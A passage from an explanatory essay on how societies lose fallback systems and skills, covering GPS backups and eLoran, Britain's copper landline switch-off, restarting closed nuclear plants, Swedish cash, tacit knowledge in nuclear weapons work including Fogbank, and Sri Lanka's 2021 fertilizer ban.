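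Most of the increase since 2017 comes from assuming a seven-day outage instead of a five-day one, which adds £2.1 billion. Greater use of satellite navigation adds £1.17 billion, but better backups offset almost exactly that amount. For instance, drivers had moved from dedicated satnavs to smartphones, which can also estimate their position from Wi-Fi and phone masts. Dependence on a technology can therefore grow without making an outage more costly if the fallback improves at the same pace.

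| | O’Connor and colleagues (US) | Flytkjær and Sabri (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of outage | 30 days | 7 days |
| Total loss | $30.3 billion ($45.4 billion in planting season) | £7.6 billion |
| Average loss per day | $1.0 billion | £1.1 billion |
| Emergency services | No separate estimate | £3.5 billion |
| Shipping, ports and fishing | $10.4 billion | £1.5 billion |
| Mobile networks | $9.8 billion | None |
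| Farming | $15.1 billion in planting season | £0.2 billion |
| Finance | Negligible | None |

Britain has less than a sixth of the American economy's output, so its higher daily loss must come largely from differences in method. Nearly half of the British total falls on emergency services, which the American study did not treat as a sector. The researchers also made different assumptions about holdover. The American figures imply that mobile networks would lose about $1.2 billion in the first seven days. The British study assumed they would lose nothing in that time, extending a 2017 judgement that covered only five days.

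Neither study tested whether the backups work. Flytkjær and Sabri assumed that existing backups would operate as planned, and warned that their interviewees may have been complacent or reluctant to admit a weakness. They also noted that many users have lost the skills and equipment for older methods such as paper maps and sextants. If the backups are worse than their owners believe, losses would be higher than estimated.

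### Jamming and spoofing

GPS signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. A jammer can drown them out with radio noise, and a spoofer can broadcast imitations that make a receiver report the wrong position or time. In a 2013 experiment, researchers from the University of Texas used false signals to steer a superyacht off course without alerting its crew.

Spoofing is harder to guard against than an outage because people turn to a fallback only when they know they need it. O'Connor and colleagues found that financial firms worried more about false signals than about an obvious 30-day outage. Their electricity experts warned that grid operators might keep trusting faulty measurements until someone noticed. An estimate that assumes everyone knows GPS has failed could therefore understate the harm from spoofing.

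GPS interference has affected ships and aircraft in recent years. In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah, and analysts at the maritime data company Windward attributed the accident to GPS interference. Crews can still navigate by radar, charts and sight, but these help only if the crew doubts the GPS position in time.

On 31 August 2025, an aircraft carrying European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen landed safely at Plovdiv, Bulgaria. The Commission said that GPS jamming had affected the flight. The tracking service Flightradar24 disputed this because data transmitted by the aircraft indicated good GPS reception throughout the flight. Whether or not GPS was jammed, the crew could use the airport's ground-based landing system. Flytkjær and Sabri found that false signals around Heathrow would also be unlikely to disrupt arriving flights,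 since landing procedures there do not use satellites.

Flytkjær and Sabri expected far more disruption from jamming at the port of Dover. Ferries would slow down, and visiting drivers who lost their satnavs would hold up traffic at the port entrance. A 24-hour disruption could leave more than 850 lorries in a queue over 10 kilometres long. They put the upper limit of the loss at £334 million, the value of the goods that pass through Dover in a day, though most delayed goods would still arrive.

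### The return of eLoran

A British eLoran system with three masts would cost about £50 million over 15 years, according to the 2017 London Economics study as summarised in RNT Foundation's *$1.32B/day Damage w/o GNSS* (2017). The foundation campaigns for backups to GPS. If *C* is the cost of the system, *L* the loss from an outage and *s* the share of that loss the system would prevent, it pays for itself when the probability of an outage over its lifetime exceeds

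*C* / (*s* × *L*).

If eLoran prevented a tenth of the £5.2 billion loss from a five-day outage, the masts would justify their cost as long as the chance of such an outage over 15 years was at least about 10%. If it prevented half the loss, the threshold would be about 2%. The calculation leaves out the cost of receivers, which could be substantial, but it suggests that the masts are cheap relative to the losses they could prevent.

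Individual users have much less reason to pay. O'Connor and colleagues asked electricity experts what a large utility would pay for eLoran, and the answers ranged from $10,000 to $100,000 a year. London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination* found signs of a market failure in Britain, because a company's direct benefit from buying backup timing is too small to reflect the wider damage from a disruption. A phone company, for example, bears only part of the harm when its customers cannot call an ambulance.

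Britain ended its prototype eLoran service for ships at the end of 2015 because neighbouring countries were closing the transmitters the service relied on. A station at Anthorn in Cumbria continued to broadcast a time signal. The government proposed a national eLoran system in its 2023 plan for more resilient navigation and timing, and in late 2025 it announced funding for the system.

South Korea had a more immediate reason to act because North Korea has repeatedly jammed GPS near the border. South Korea set out to convert two old Loran-C stations and added a test transmitter near Incheon, aiming for an accuracy of about 20 metres in nearby ports. China and Russia have kept their own Loran-type networks.

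South Korea was able to reuse its stations, whereas the United States would have had to rebuild some of its own. Besides new transmitters, eLoran requires receivers for ships, phone networks and power companies, and manufacturers have little reason to make them until a signal is available.

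## Copper telephone lines, closed nuclear plants and the point of no return

South Korea could convert its old Loran-C stations because they were still standing. Most retired systems can be brought back for a while, until their owners have lost too much of what they would need to do it. The point of no return is the step after which reviving the old system would take as long or cost as much as building a new one. Britain's copper telephone network and Germany's nuclear plants, which could have served as fallbacks for what replaced them, are approaching or passing that point.

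### Britain's copper telephone network

A simple corded phone on a traditional landline works in a power cut because the telephone exchange powers it, at about 50 volts, through the same pair of copper wires that carries the voice. Batteries keep the exchange running if the mains fails. Internet calling turns the voice into data and sends it through a router in the home, which stops working in a power cut. Optical fibre carries light, so the exchange cannot power the router through it.

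Manufacturers designed much other equipment for a line that was always on. Fire and burglar alarms use it, as do emergency phones in lifts and some shop card terminals. The most sensitive use is telecare, which includes the pendant alarms that let elderly or disabled people call for help after a fall. About 2 million people in Britain use telecare, according to the UK government's *Telecare National Action Plan*.

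The telecoms industry announced in 2017 that it would close the old network by the end of 2025. In December 2023 the government said there had been "serious incidents" in which telecare devices failed after companies moved their users to digital lines, as Community Care's *Government unveils plan to prevent risks to telecare users from digital switchover* (2025) reports. BT, which runs the old network, then moved the deadline to 31 January 2027. Its infrastructure arm, Openreach, has ruled out another extension, according to TechRadar's *Openreach*. By October 2026, about 15 million lines had moved and more than a million had not.

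Phone companies give vulnerable customers a free battery that keeps the phone working for an hour or more. The Digital Poverty Alliance points out in *DPA backs calls to delay digital landline switchover to 2030* that power cuts in some areas last 24 hours or longer and can take down the mobile signal too. Torcuil Crichton, the MP for the Western Isles, told Parliament that the batteries were "simply not adequate", according to IBTimes UK's *Rural Residents Fear Landline Switchover Could Cut Off Emergency Calls*. An hour is probably enough for most households, but isolated households are most likely to need the phone during a storm.

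The copper network began to decay long before its closing date. Investment slowed as companies spent on fibre, and faults increased. Manufacturers have stopped making spare parts, according to CCMA's *The Big Switch Off*, and ISPreview reports that engineers who know the equipment are retiring. BT was already calling the network "increasingly fragile" when it announced the delay, according to Silicon UK's *BT Extends Deadline For PSTN Switch To Digital Landlines*. The extra thirteen months protected telecare users but also extended reliance on equipment that was getting harder to repair.

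The lack of parts for the old switches may matter less than it seems, because new electronics can replace a switch as long as a copper pair still runs from the exchange to the house. Homes that cannot get fibre may be able to keep their analogue phones after January, according to Playtech.ro's *Rețeaua telefonică clasică din Marea Britanie va fi oprită cât de curând*, because Openreach can install newer equipment at the local exchange to serve the existing line.

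The steps that are harder to reverse come later. Openreach plans to close most of its roughly 5,600 exchange buildings, and BT sells the copper cable it recovers. Once the buildings and cable are gone, restoring phone lines powered from the exchange would mean laying a new network to every home. Putting bigger batteries in houses and mobile masts would almost certainly be cheaper.

Poor records have made even this phased withdrawal difficult, despite nine years' notice. According to ITPro's *Openreach issues last-ditch warning over legacy business lines*, about 44,000 multi-line and ISDN services were still active in November 2026, many of them in hospitals, schools and emergency services. ISDN is an older type of digital line used for business switchboards. None of these 44,000 services can use the temporary emergency service that will keep basic calls working for some other customers. An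 Openreach director warned that organisations could overlook an old line because nobody realises what depends on it. The fire and rescue service started looking six years ago and identified more than 5,000 lines to move.

### The restart of Palisades

A nuclear plant goes through more distinct stages after it closes. The operator removes the fuel and gives up permission to generate power, and many of the staff leave. Workers may then flush the primary circuit, which carries water through the reactor, with chemicals to remove radioactive deposits. Later they cut up the components inside the reactor, take out the steam generators and finally dismantle the pressure vessel, the thick steel container that held the fuel. Operators have replaced steam generators at many working plants, but engineers generally treat the pressure vessel as irreplaceable. Once it is dismantled, restarting the plant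 would mean building a new reactor on the old site.

No American plant has yet returned to service after entering decommissioning. Palisades, an 805-megawatt plant in Michigan that closed in May 2022, is the closest to doing so. Its owner, Entergy, transferred it to Holtec to be dismantled. Holtec removed the fuel within weeks but soon decided to try to reopen the plant, and in early 2023 it approached the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC said publicly that Holtec would have to restore the plant's licensing basis, return its components to a safe condition and make any upgrades the restored licence required.

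Holtec recovered the legal permission in August 2025, but the repairs took longer. An inspection in 2024 had found cracks in thousands of steam generator tubes, which keep the reactor's radioactive water apart from the water that becomes steam for the turbine. Michigan Public (2025) reported that opponents of the restart blamed Holtec for not protecting the steam generators properly when the plant went offline. The plant had already run for about fifty years, so some of the damage may be older. But if the opponents are right, a lapse in routine maintenance seriously damaged the plant before anyone started dismantling the reactor.

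Holtec also repaired welds, cleaned the primary circuit and refurbished the turbine generator. The federal government guaranteed up to $1.52 billion in loans for the project, and Michigan contributed $150 million, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Holtec at first expected to supply the grid in October 2025, then in early 2026. Its contract with two rural electricity cooperatives now requires it to deliver power by March 2027, according to WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026).

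Fuel loading began at the end of August 2026 and stopped in September after a fuel assembly tilted out of position. Engineers took two weeks to design, build and deliver a machine to retrieve it, so Holtec evidently still had capable suppliers. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reported on 30 November that all the fuel was in place and the reactor vessel closed. Holtec still had to test the safety systems, heat the plant to operating temperature and start the nuclear reaction. Palisades was not generating electricity four and a half years after it closed and nearly four years after Holtec approached the regulator.

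This is a long restoration for a plant in favourable condition, with an operating licence that ran until 2031 and a reactor that nobody had cut up. Some people also doubt that the restored plant will be safe. Alan Blind, a retired engineer who once worked at Palisades, petitioned the regulator to stop Holtec from loading fuel. He argued that the company had not met requirements for reporting the state of the tubes (Michigan Public, *Palisades nuclear power plant returns to operating status three years after shutdown*, 2025).

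Owners also plan to restart a unit at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, partly to supply AI data centres. They closed the reactors in 2019 and 2020 and left them largely intact. American rules give owners decades to finish dismantling a plant, which keeps a restart possible, though the rules were not written for that purpose.

### Germany's closed reactors

German law instead requires operators to begin dismantling a plant "immediately" after it goes offline, according to Clean Energy Wire. Germany closed eight reactors in 2011 after the Fukushima accident in Japan, a few more in the following years, three at the end of 2021 and its last three in April 2023. Markus Krebber, the head of the energy company RWE, said in November 2024 that Three Mile Island was easier to bring back than RWE's reactors because its owner had mothballed it, S&P Global reported.

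Estimates of how long a German restart would take have grown. In 2022, the head of the association of TÜV inspection companies said the three units closed in December 2021 could be running again within "months or weeks", according to Balkan Green Energy News. In March 2025 KernD, a nuclear industry association, proposed reopening up to six plants by 2030 at a cost of €1 billion to €3 billion each, according to Brussels Signal (2025). A 2026 report by the Radiant Energy Group, written with the pro-nuclear group Nuklearia, assumes that dismantling stops in January 2027 and puts the first power about four years later. These estimates cover different sets of reactors, so they do not precisely measure how fast the ability to restart declined. But even among these sources, which all considered a restart feasible, the estimates rose from weeks or months to years.

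Supporters also disagree about which plants they could save. *Brussels Signal* reported that acid flushing had made the primary circuits at Grohnde and Brokdorf permanently unusable, but Radiant lists both plants among its first candidates for restart, according to ParlamentníListy.cz's *Německá chyba, kterou nelze opravit?*. Chemical cleaning does not always make a reactor unusable. Holtec cleaned the circuit at Palisades and then treated it to restore the metal's protective surface. But a crew preparing a plant for demolition has less reason to spare the metal, and only an inspection of the pipes could show whether they are still usable.

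Radiant's report concludes that up to 14 reactors could run again, including some that have been extensively dismantled. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) describes a June 2026 letter to the German government in which several former plant managers cited the report. They argued that Germany still has the sites and expertise, and that plants of German or similar design in countries such as Spain and Switzerland sustain the necessary skills and supply chains. They believe that the present owners have no interest in a restart because of how Germany regulates electricity companies, and that nuclear law keeps other investors out.

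The owners say the obstacles are also physical. According to Világgazdaság's *Óriási csalódás* (2026), EnBW called the dismantling of its five plants essentially irreversible, and PreussenElektra, which owns Isar 2, Brokdorf and Grohnde, said its plants could no longer restart safely. Both companies have contracts and budgets for dismantling, so they are not neutral, but they know the condition of their reactors better than anyone else.

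Radiant's cost estimate of €11.9 billion has drawn more criticism. taz's *Nach Forderungen aus Union* reports that the economics ministry told a parliamentary committee that Radiant's report did not account clearly for licensing, financing or waste disposal, and that nobody could produce a reliable figure from the available information. In another Bundestag committee, the Greens called Radiant's work pseudoscientific, saying it relied on newspaper articles and anonymous statements. Palisades is a further reason for doubt, because Radiant allows German plants, some with major parts already cut out, about the same time that Holtec has needed for a reactor that nobody had dismantled.

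Isar 2, a closed nuclear plant in Bavaria, is physically close to the point of no return. In October 2026 PreussenElektra received the second and final dismantling permit, which covers the pressure vessel and the concrete shield around it, according to Antenne Bayern's *Der Rückbau von Isar und die Frage*. Workers were already cutting up the components inside the vessel and preparing to remove the steam generators. The site's staff averaged 50 years old, and the company expected that within a few years it would have too few specialists even to dismantle the plant.

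Chancellor Friedrich Merz calls Germany's nuclear phase-out irreversible, but several of the barriers are political. His coalition partner opposes a return to nuclear power, and parliament would have to change the law. A new majority could do that within months, but it could not reassemble a dismantled pressure vessel. Germany has managed without the plants by using other power stations and imports, so losing the option to restart them has not left the country without electricity.

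### Swedish cash

Sweden intervened while its cash system still worked. The share of Swedes who had used cash for their most recent purchase fell from about 40% in 2010 to about 10% in the early 2020s, according to surveys by the Riksbank, the central bank. Banks stopped handling cash at many branches, which made it less convenient and reduced its use further. Officials worried that a cyberattack or a long power cut would leave people unable to buy food.

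Since 2021, Sweden's largest banks have had to ensure that no more than 0.3% of the population lives over 25 kilometres from a place to withdraw cash. The state imposed this requirement, but the banks bear most of the cost. The Riksbank has also worked with banks and retailers on card payments that work when the network is down, and aims to make them available for essentials such as food and medicine by July 2026. Shops that rarely handle cash would find offline card payments easier to accept than banknotes, but the terminals still need electricity.

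Cash works as a fallback only if people can get banknotes and shops accept them, and Swedish shops have generally been free to refuse. In 2024 a government inquiry recommended that some sellers of essential goods be required to accept cash. Regular use would keep change in the tills and staff used to handling it, much as flying approaches manually keeps pilots in practice. It would also give the companies that transport cash a reason to stay in business.

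### The sequence of losses

A declining system usually loses its users first. Its owner then spends less on maintenance, experienced staff leave and suppliers turn to other products. Legal permission to operate lapses, and finally the infrastructure is removed. The order can change. German reactors lost their permission on the day they closed, and the telephone network lost its suppliers while millions of customers were still connected.

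| What is lost | Telephone network | Nuclear plants | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Customers move to digital lines | The reactor shuts down | Line counts and power output |
| Maintenance | Investment falls and faults rise | Parts such as steam generator tubes deteriorate | Some fault figures, but rarely the condition of the equipment |
| Staff | Engineers retire | Operators and specialists leave | Little, unless the company publishes figures |
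| Suppliers | Manufacturers stop making parts | Firms move to other work or serve plants abroad | Notices that a product is ending |
| Legal permission | A minor obstacle | The right to generate power ends | Laws and licences |
| Physical plant | Exchanges close and copper goes for scrap | Workers cut up the reactor | Demolition permits, and the demolition itself if it is outdoors |

Most of these losses are reversible individually, given time and money, but reversing several together is harder. Repairs need people who know the plant, and a regulator will not approve a restart until inspectors have checked the repairs. The physical plant is usually the last barrier because replacing it can cost as much as the whole system.

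Demolition crews blew up the cooling towers at Grafenrheinfeld in August 2024 and at Gundremmingen in October 2025, according to inSüdthüringen's *Atomenergie*. A construction company could rebuild a cooling tower, so the less visible work on the pressure vessel inside Isar 2's reactor building matters more. The dismantling permit is a better warning because the authorities issue it before the cutting starts.

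The loss of maintenance and staff is the hardest to see from outside, and it often begins early. The Palisades nuclear plant looked intact in 2024, when inspectors found cracked tubes. People who judge a retired system by whether it is still standing will tend to overestimate how easily it could return to service.

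## Nuclear weapons and the loss of unwritten know-how

A factory can be hard to revive even if its buildings and blueprints survive, because its workers never wrote down everything they knew. Nuclear weapons are a demanding test of how much this unwritten knowledge matters, because governments have spent decades recording how to make them and strategists commonly say that nobody can uninvent them.

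In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented is only partly true. Anyone can copy explicit knowledge, such as an equation or a drawing, and it is almost impossible to lose once enough copies exist. Tacit knowledge fades when people stop practising, and it is lost if they retire before anyone has learned it from them.

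If all design and production of nuclear weapons stopped for two generations, a government that wanted the bomb again would still have the physics and the drawings, but it would have to redevelop the unwritten know-how. MacKenzie and Spinardi saw no reason why this should be easier than it was the first time. They called such a loss "uninvention" in a qualified sense, since the idea of the weapon would survive.

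### What the designers knew

The physicists who planned Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, expected a small job. MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines*, his book version of the argument, that the first plan in 1942 provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The basic idea of the bomb was in place by April 1943. The physicists still had some unpleasant surprises, but much of the unexpected work was practical engineering.

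Designers have since put much of their knowledge into computer programs, some of them a million lines long. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired laboratory staff, who said these programs still left out important physics. The staff considered a prediction fairly good if it came within 25% of the actual size of the explosion. Knowing when to trust the program took judgement, and a new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but could not.

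Manufacturing depended on skill too. Workers who prepared metal surfaces for bonding judged by eye when a surface was clean, because no instrument did it as well. For each type of weapon, designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, received 150 to 200 reports a month about nicked or scratched parts and had to decide which defects mattered.

Many of the designers had a motive to stress their own judgement, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests and said that only testing kept their judgement sound. But the minority who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge was important, and so did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. A more serious limitation is that most of the designers had worked only on sophisticated warheads, and a simpler bomb might demand less judgement.

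### Attempts to copy the bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, gave the Soviets a detailed description and diagram of the first American bomb. Soviet scientists decided to copy the bomb, but they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, said his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments.

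Britain had more than twenty scientists at Los Alamos during the war, and some of them later wrote a manual for the bomb from memory. Britain still took five years to build its copy. The builders knew what the finished parts should be like but often did not know how to make them, and they eventually changed the design, partly for safety. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a proven design and that Pakistani engineers then needed several years to master it.

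These programmes also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes years, so how long they took does not show how hard the design work was. Livermore is a useful comparison because it had American nuclear material and access to the Los Alamos documents from the start. Its first three tests, in 1953 and 1954, were failures or disappointments. But Livermore was trying new designs, so these results are weak evidence of how hard it is to copy an old one.

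From the mid-1970s, Iraq acquired advanced equipment, computer programs and published research, but it still had no weapon by 1991. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 accounts for some of the delay. MacKenzie also blames a shortage of skilled people, which hampered both uranium production and weapon design. Together, these cases make it doubtful that documents and equipment are enough, but they do not establish how much time the lack of skill added.

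### Fogbank

The United States has since had to restart production of a classified material code-named Fogbank, which is used in the W76 warhead for submarine-launched Trident missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s. In the early 1990s the government decided to end production and dismantle the production facility, leaving only a small pilot plant.

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and found that it needed more of a material called Fogbank. The agency had kept few records of how to make the material, and almost everyone who knew how had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the congressional auditor, GAO.

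NNSA recognised the danger and planned to open a new production facility by March 2005, two years before it needed to start full production. Meanwhile, it would practise in the pilot plant and consider a substitute material. The new facility opened about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003 because NNSA moved the money to other warheads, and resumed on a smaller scale than planned. NNSA shelved the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again, although a review of an earlier warhead programme had already warned that this assumption is often wrong.

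In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems in the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to repair the process, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep the Pantex assembly plant in Texas on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice. The Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads while it waited.

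Los Alamos explained the failure in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and the new facility made Fogbank that was purer than the original. But the warhead needed one of the original impurities, so engineers had to revise the process to keep it in.

The records had not identified the impurity as essential, probably because nobody at the old facility knew that it was. If so, Fogbank differs from the losses that MacKenzie and Spinardi described, because a retired chemist could not have passed on what she never knew. She might, however, have noticed sooner that a new batch was wrong. The original process worked partly by luck, so the surest way to preserve it was to keep making the material.

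The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces the agency's denial that it ever lost the recipe. NNSA attributed the trouble to building a complex process from scratch after experienced staff had retired. This can be reconciled with GAO's account, because NNSA had enough of a recipe to make Fogbank, but the Fogbank it made by following that recipe did not work.

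The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns for arms reductions, argued that GAO had found bad management, not a lack of expertise. Bad management did make the problem worse. The new facility opened late by almost exactly as long as the warhead was delayed, and an earlier start would have left more time to find the fault, but the late opening does not explain why the fault was there.

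NNSA said it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, about a year after the bad batches came to light. Counting from 2000, restoring production took about eight years, although the agency spent much of that time building the facility or short of money. The $69 million was about 2% of the refurbishment programme's estimated cost of $3.1 billion. *Curating the Stockpile*, by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, another campaign group, concluded that the agency had only needed to give the problem some emphasis. But NNSA had national laboratories to help it and the old warheads stayed in service throughout, whereas few organisations could wait eight years to recover a lost process.

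### How many practitioners a skill needs

Fogbank had lost nearly all its experts at once. A community can also lose a difficult skill slowly, while some people still practise it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained how this happens in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004).

In his model, everyone in a group of *N* people tries to learn from the most skilled member. Most learners end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or insight, and the next generation learns from the best of them. A larger group is more likely to produce someone who surpasses the teacher. Write *α* for how far the most common result falls short of the teacher's skill, and *β* for how widely learners vary. Average skill then changes in each generation by

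−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

The group keeps the skill only if this is zero or more, which means that *N* must be at least

*N*\* = e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577).

If *α* is five times *β*, the group needs about 83 people. If the skill is somewhat harder to learn, so that *α* is six times *β*, it needs about 227. A shrinking group would therefore lose its hardest skills first and might keep simple ones indefinitely.

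Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand Aboriginal Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tools than mainland peoples. Their ancestors had made bone tools, but these disappear from the archaeological record by about 3,500 years ago. Henrich argued that the island's population was too small to maintain the harder skills and too isolated to relearn them from neighbours.

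Critics have challenged both the history and the model. Dwight Read, another anthropologist, argued in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on their environment than on their numbers, so the Tasmanians may have had all the tools they needed. Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016) that the model assumes people can find and copy the best practitioner, whereas children in small societies often learn from their parents. They also argued that evidence from real societies does not consistently link larger populations to more complex technology.

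The Tasmanian evidence for the theory is therefore weak, but experiments provide stronger support. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of two to sixteen people learn to make virtual tools in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at preserving a complicated design. However, the game lasts only hours, so the experiment cannot show how many people are needed to sustain a real craft over several generations.

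There have always been few nuclear weapon designers. One of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees counted about fifty good ones in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* reports that Linton Brooks later said, while head of NNSA, that everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to service would fit in one bus.

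Henrich's thresholds do not apply directly to these designers, because the laboratories choose and train them and give them written records. In his model, good records should reduce *α*, so that a smaller group of practitioners could sustain the skill, though nobody has measured by how much. Records would not replace the experience of seeing a design succeed or fail in a full nuclear test, and fewer designers have that experience each year.

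### Later successes and better simulation

The history of nuclear weapons also contains strong evidence against uninvention. By the mid-1990s, five countries had followed the United States in exploding an atomic device. All five seem to have succeeded at their first attempt, though most had little contact with anyone who had built one. Four had also developed hydrogen bombs, and three of those had moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs faster than the United States did. However, most analysts regard North Korea's first test, in 2006, as a partial failure.

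MacKenzie accepts much of this. Knowing that a weapon is possible encourages a government to keep trying, and civilian nuclear power teaches some of the same skills. He also could not rule out an easier route to a crude weapon. He compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a programme without necessarily stopping it. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) likewise treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one of the things that make disarmament hard to reverse, along with changes to materials and institutions. The claim about a two-generation gap remains untested, because no country has stopped nuclear weapons work for that long and then tried to restart it.

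Better simulation could make recovery easier. The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992 and gave its laboratories some of the world's most powerful computers, along with facilities for experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. These have helped train new designers, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*. By 2007, during the Fogbank delay, simulations had improved enough to give NNSA more confidence in a substitute.

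Simulation can also make people overconfident. During a three-year pause in testing that began in 1958, some experienced staff left and those who remained grew more confident in their computer programs. A later test showed that they had severely underestimated how ageing affected weapons, which cast doubt on much of the arsenal. Today's programs are far better, and the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi met believed they understood that particular problem. Even so, senior laboratory managers quoted by the Institute for Advanced Study said that confidence in the weapons ultimately rests on expert judgement.

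### What records can preserve

Records can preserve designs, measurements and the reasons for a decision. Old test results are especially valuable because designers do not use a new computer program until it can reproduce them. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes both an archive and new ways of teaching weapons knowledge, so the laboratory does not rely on documents alone.

A written procedure cannot give its reader the judgment that comes from practice, and it leaves out whatever its author never noticed. It can also become impossible to follow because, as MacKenzie's interviewees pointed out, suppliers close, new batches of a material differ from old ones, and safety rules prohibit ingredients that were once routine. GAO's Allison Bawden warned Congress in 2020 that future warheads would need explosives that NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993.

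The best way to check a set of records is to have people who were not involved in the original work use them to repeat it. When NNSA resumed work at its Fogbank pilot plant in 2004, staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the material, which gave them time to adjust before full production. A benefits office could run a much cheaper check by giving new recruits its old manual and a hundred closed claims, then comparing their decisions with those of the original caseworkers.

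## Synthetic fertilizer and Sri Lanka's 2021 ban

People can also become unable to give up a technology even when they remember how they managed without it. Farmers grew food without synthetic nitrogen fertilizer for thousands of years, and some still do. But the world's population has more than quadrupled since chemists learned to make it, and the older methods could not feed everyone from today's farmland. Sri Lanka's government learned how hard it is to go back to those methods in 2021, when it banned imports of chemical fertilizer with two weeks' notice.

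### The Haber-Bosch process

Plants need nitrogen to make proteins, but they cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up 78% of the air. Each harvest removes nitrogen from the field, so yields stay low unless the farmer replaces it. Farmers used to do this with manure, crop waste, and plants such as beans and clover, whose roots house bacteria that convert nitrogen from the air into a form plants can use. In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber patented a way to make ammonia, which contains usable nitrogen, by combining nitrogen and hydrogen at high temperature and pressure. Carl Bosch developed it into an industrial process. Factories now usually get the hydrogen from natural gas, and they turn much of the ammonia into urea, the most common nitrogen fertilizer.

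### How many people it feeds

Erisman and colleagues (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, estimated that Haber-Bosch nitrogen fed 44% of the world's population in 2000 and 48% in 2008. They compared the actual population with the number of people that farming could have supported without the process. They estimated the second number by assuming that better seeds, machinery and other improvements would have raised productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000.

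A simplified version of the calculation gives nearly the same answer. By their estimate, a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. If other improvements alone had raised the first figure by 20%, the share of people who depend on the fertilizer would be

1 − (1.9 × 1.2) / 4.3 ≈ 47%.

The answer is sensitive to the 20%. If other improvements had raised productivity by 50%, the share would be about 34%.

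The energy and food scholar Vaclav Smil had earlier put the share of people fed by synthetic fertilizer at almost two-fifths (Smil, in *Detonator of the population explosion*), and Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed* finds that published estimates tend to converge on a similar share. All such estimates involve a guess about how farming would have developed without synthetic fertilizer. A narrower figure from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) counts only people fed by imported nitrogen fertilizer, nearly 1.07 billion according to Food Ingredients First's *Strait of Hormuz crisis exposes fertilizer supply risks and food security pressures*.

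These figures describe current farming and diets, both of which are wasteful. In 2005 farms used about 100 million tonnes of Haber-Bosch nitrogen, but people consumed only 17 million tonnes of nitrogen in their food. Much of the rest escaped into the air and water. The world could therefore manage with less fertilizer, given time to change how it farms and eats.

### Growth beyond the old methods

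The world came to depend on synthetic fertilizer because it had many more people to feed, even though the ability to farm without it survived. Retraining every farmer in the methods of 1908 would therefore not produce enough food for a population that is now more than four times as large. Pilots who lose their flying skill, by contrast, become less able to do a task that has stayed the same.

The same thing could happen to the benefits office. Suppose it kept all its caseworkers in practice, but the AI system made decisions so cheap that parliament extended the benefit to four times as many people. If the system were then withdrawn, the caseworkers could decide a claim as well as ever, but most claimants would wait indefinitely. Testing the caseworkers' skill would not reveal this problem, so the office would have to compare the number of claims they could handle with the number it receives.

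Farming has also adapted to fertilizer in ways that make the old methods work less well. Sri Lanka began subsidising fertilizer for rice in 1962, and scientists bred its high-yield varieties assuming farmers would use plenty of it, according to IWMI, a water research institute. Traditional varieties now cover less than 1% of the country's rice land, so even a farmer who knew how to grow rice organically would probably have had the wrong seed.

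### The ban and its effect on harvests

President Gotabaya Rajapaksa announced the ban on 22 April 2021, and it took legal effect on 6 May. The ban came as a surprise, since only seven months earlier the agriculture minister was still planning to increase the use of organic fertilizer by up to 30% over three years (Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues, 2025, *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution*). The government said it was protecting public health, and many people blamed farm chemicals for a kidney disease of unknown cause in the main farming districts. Drechsel and colleagues found no study that justified a nationwide ban.

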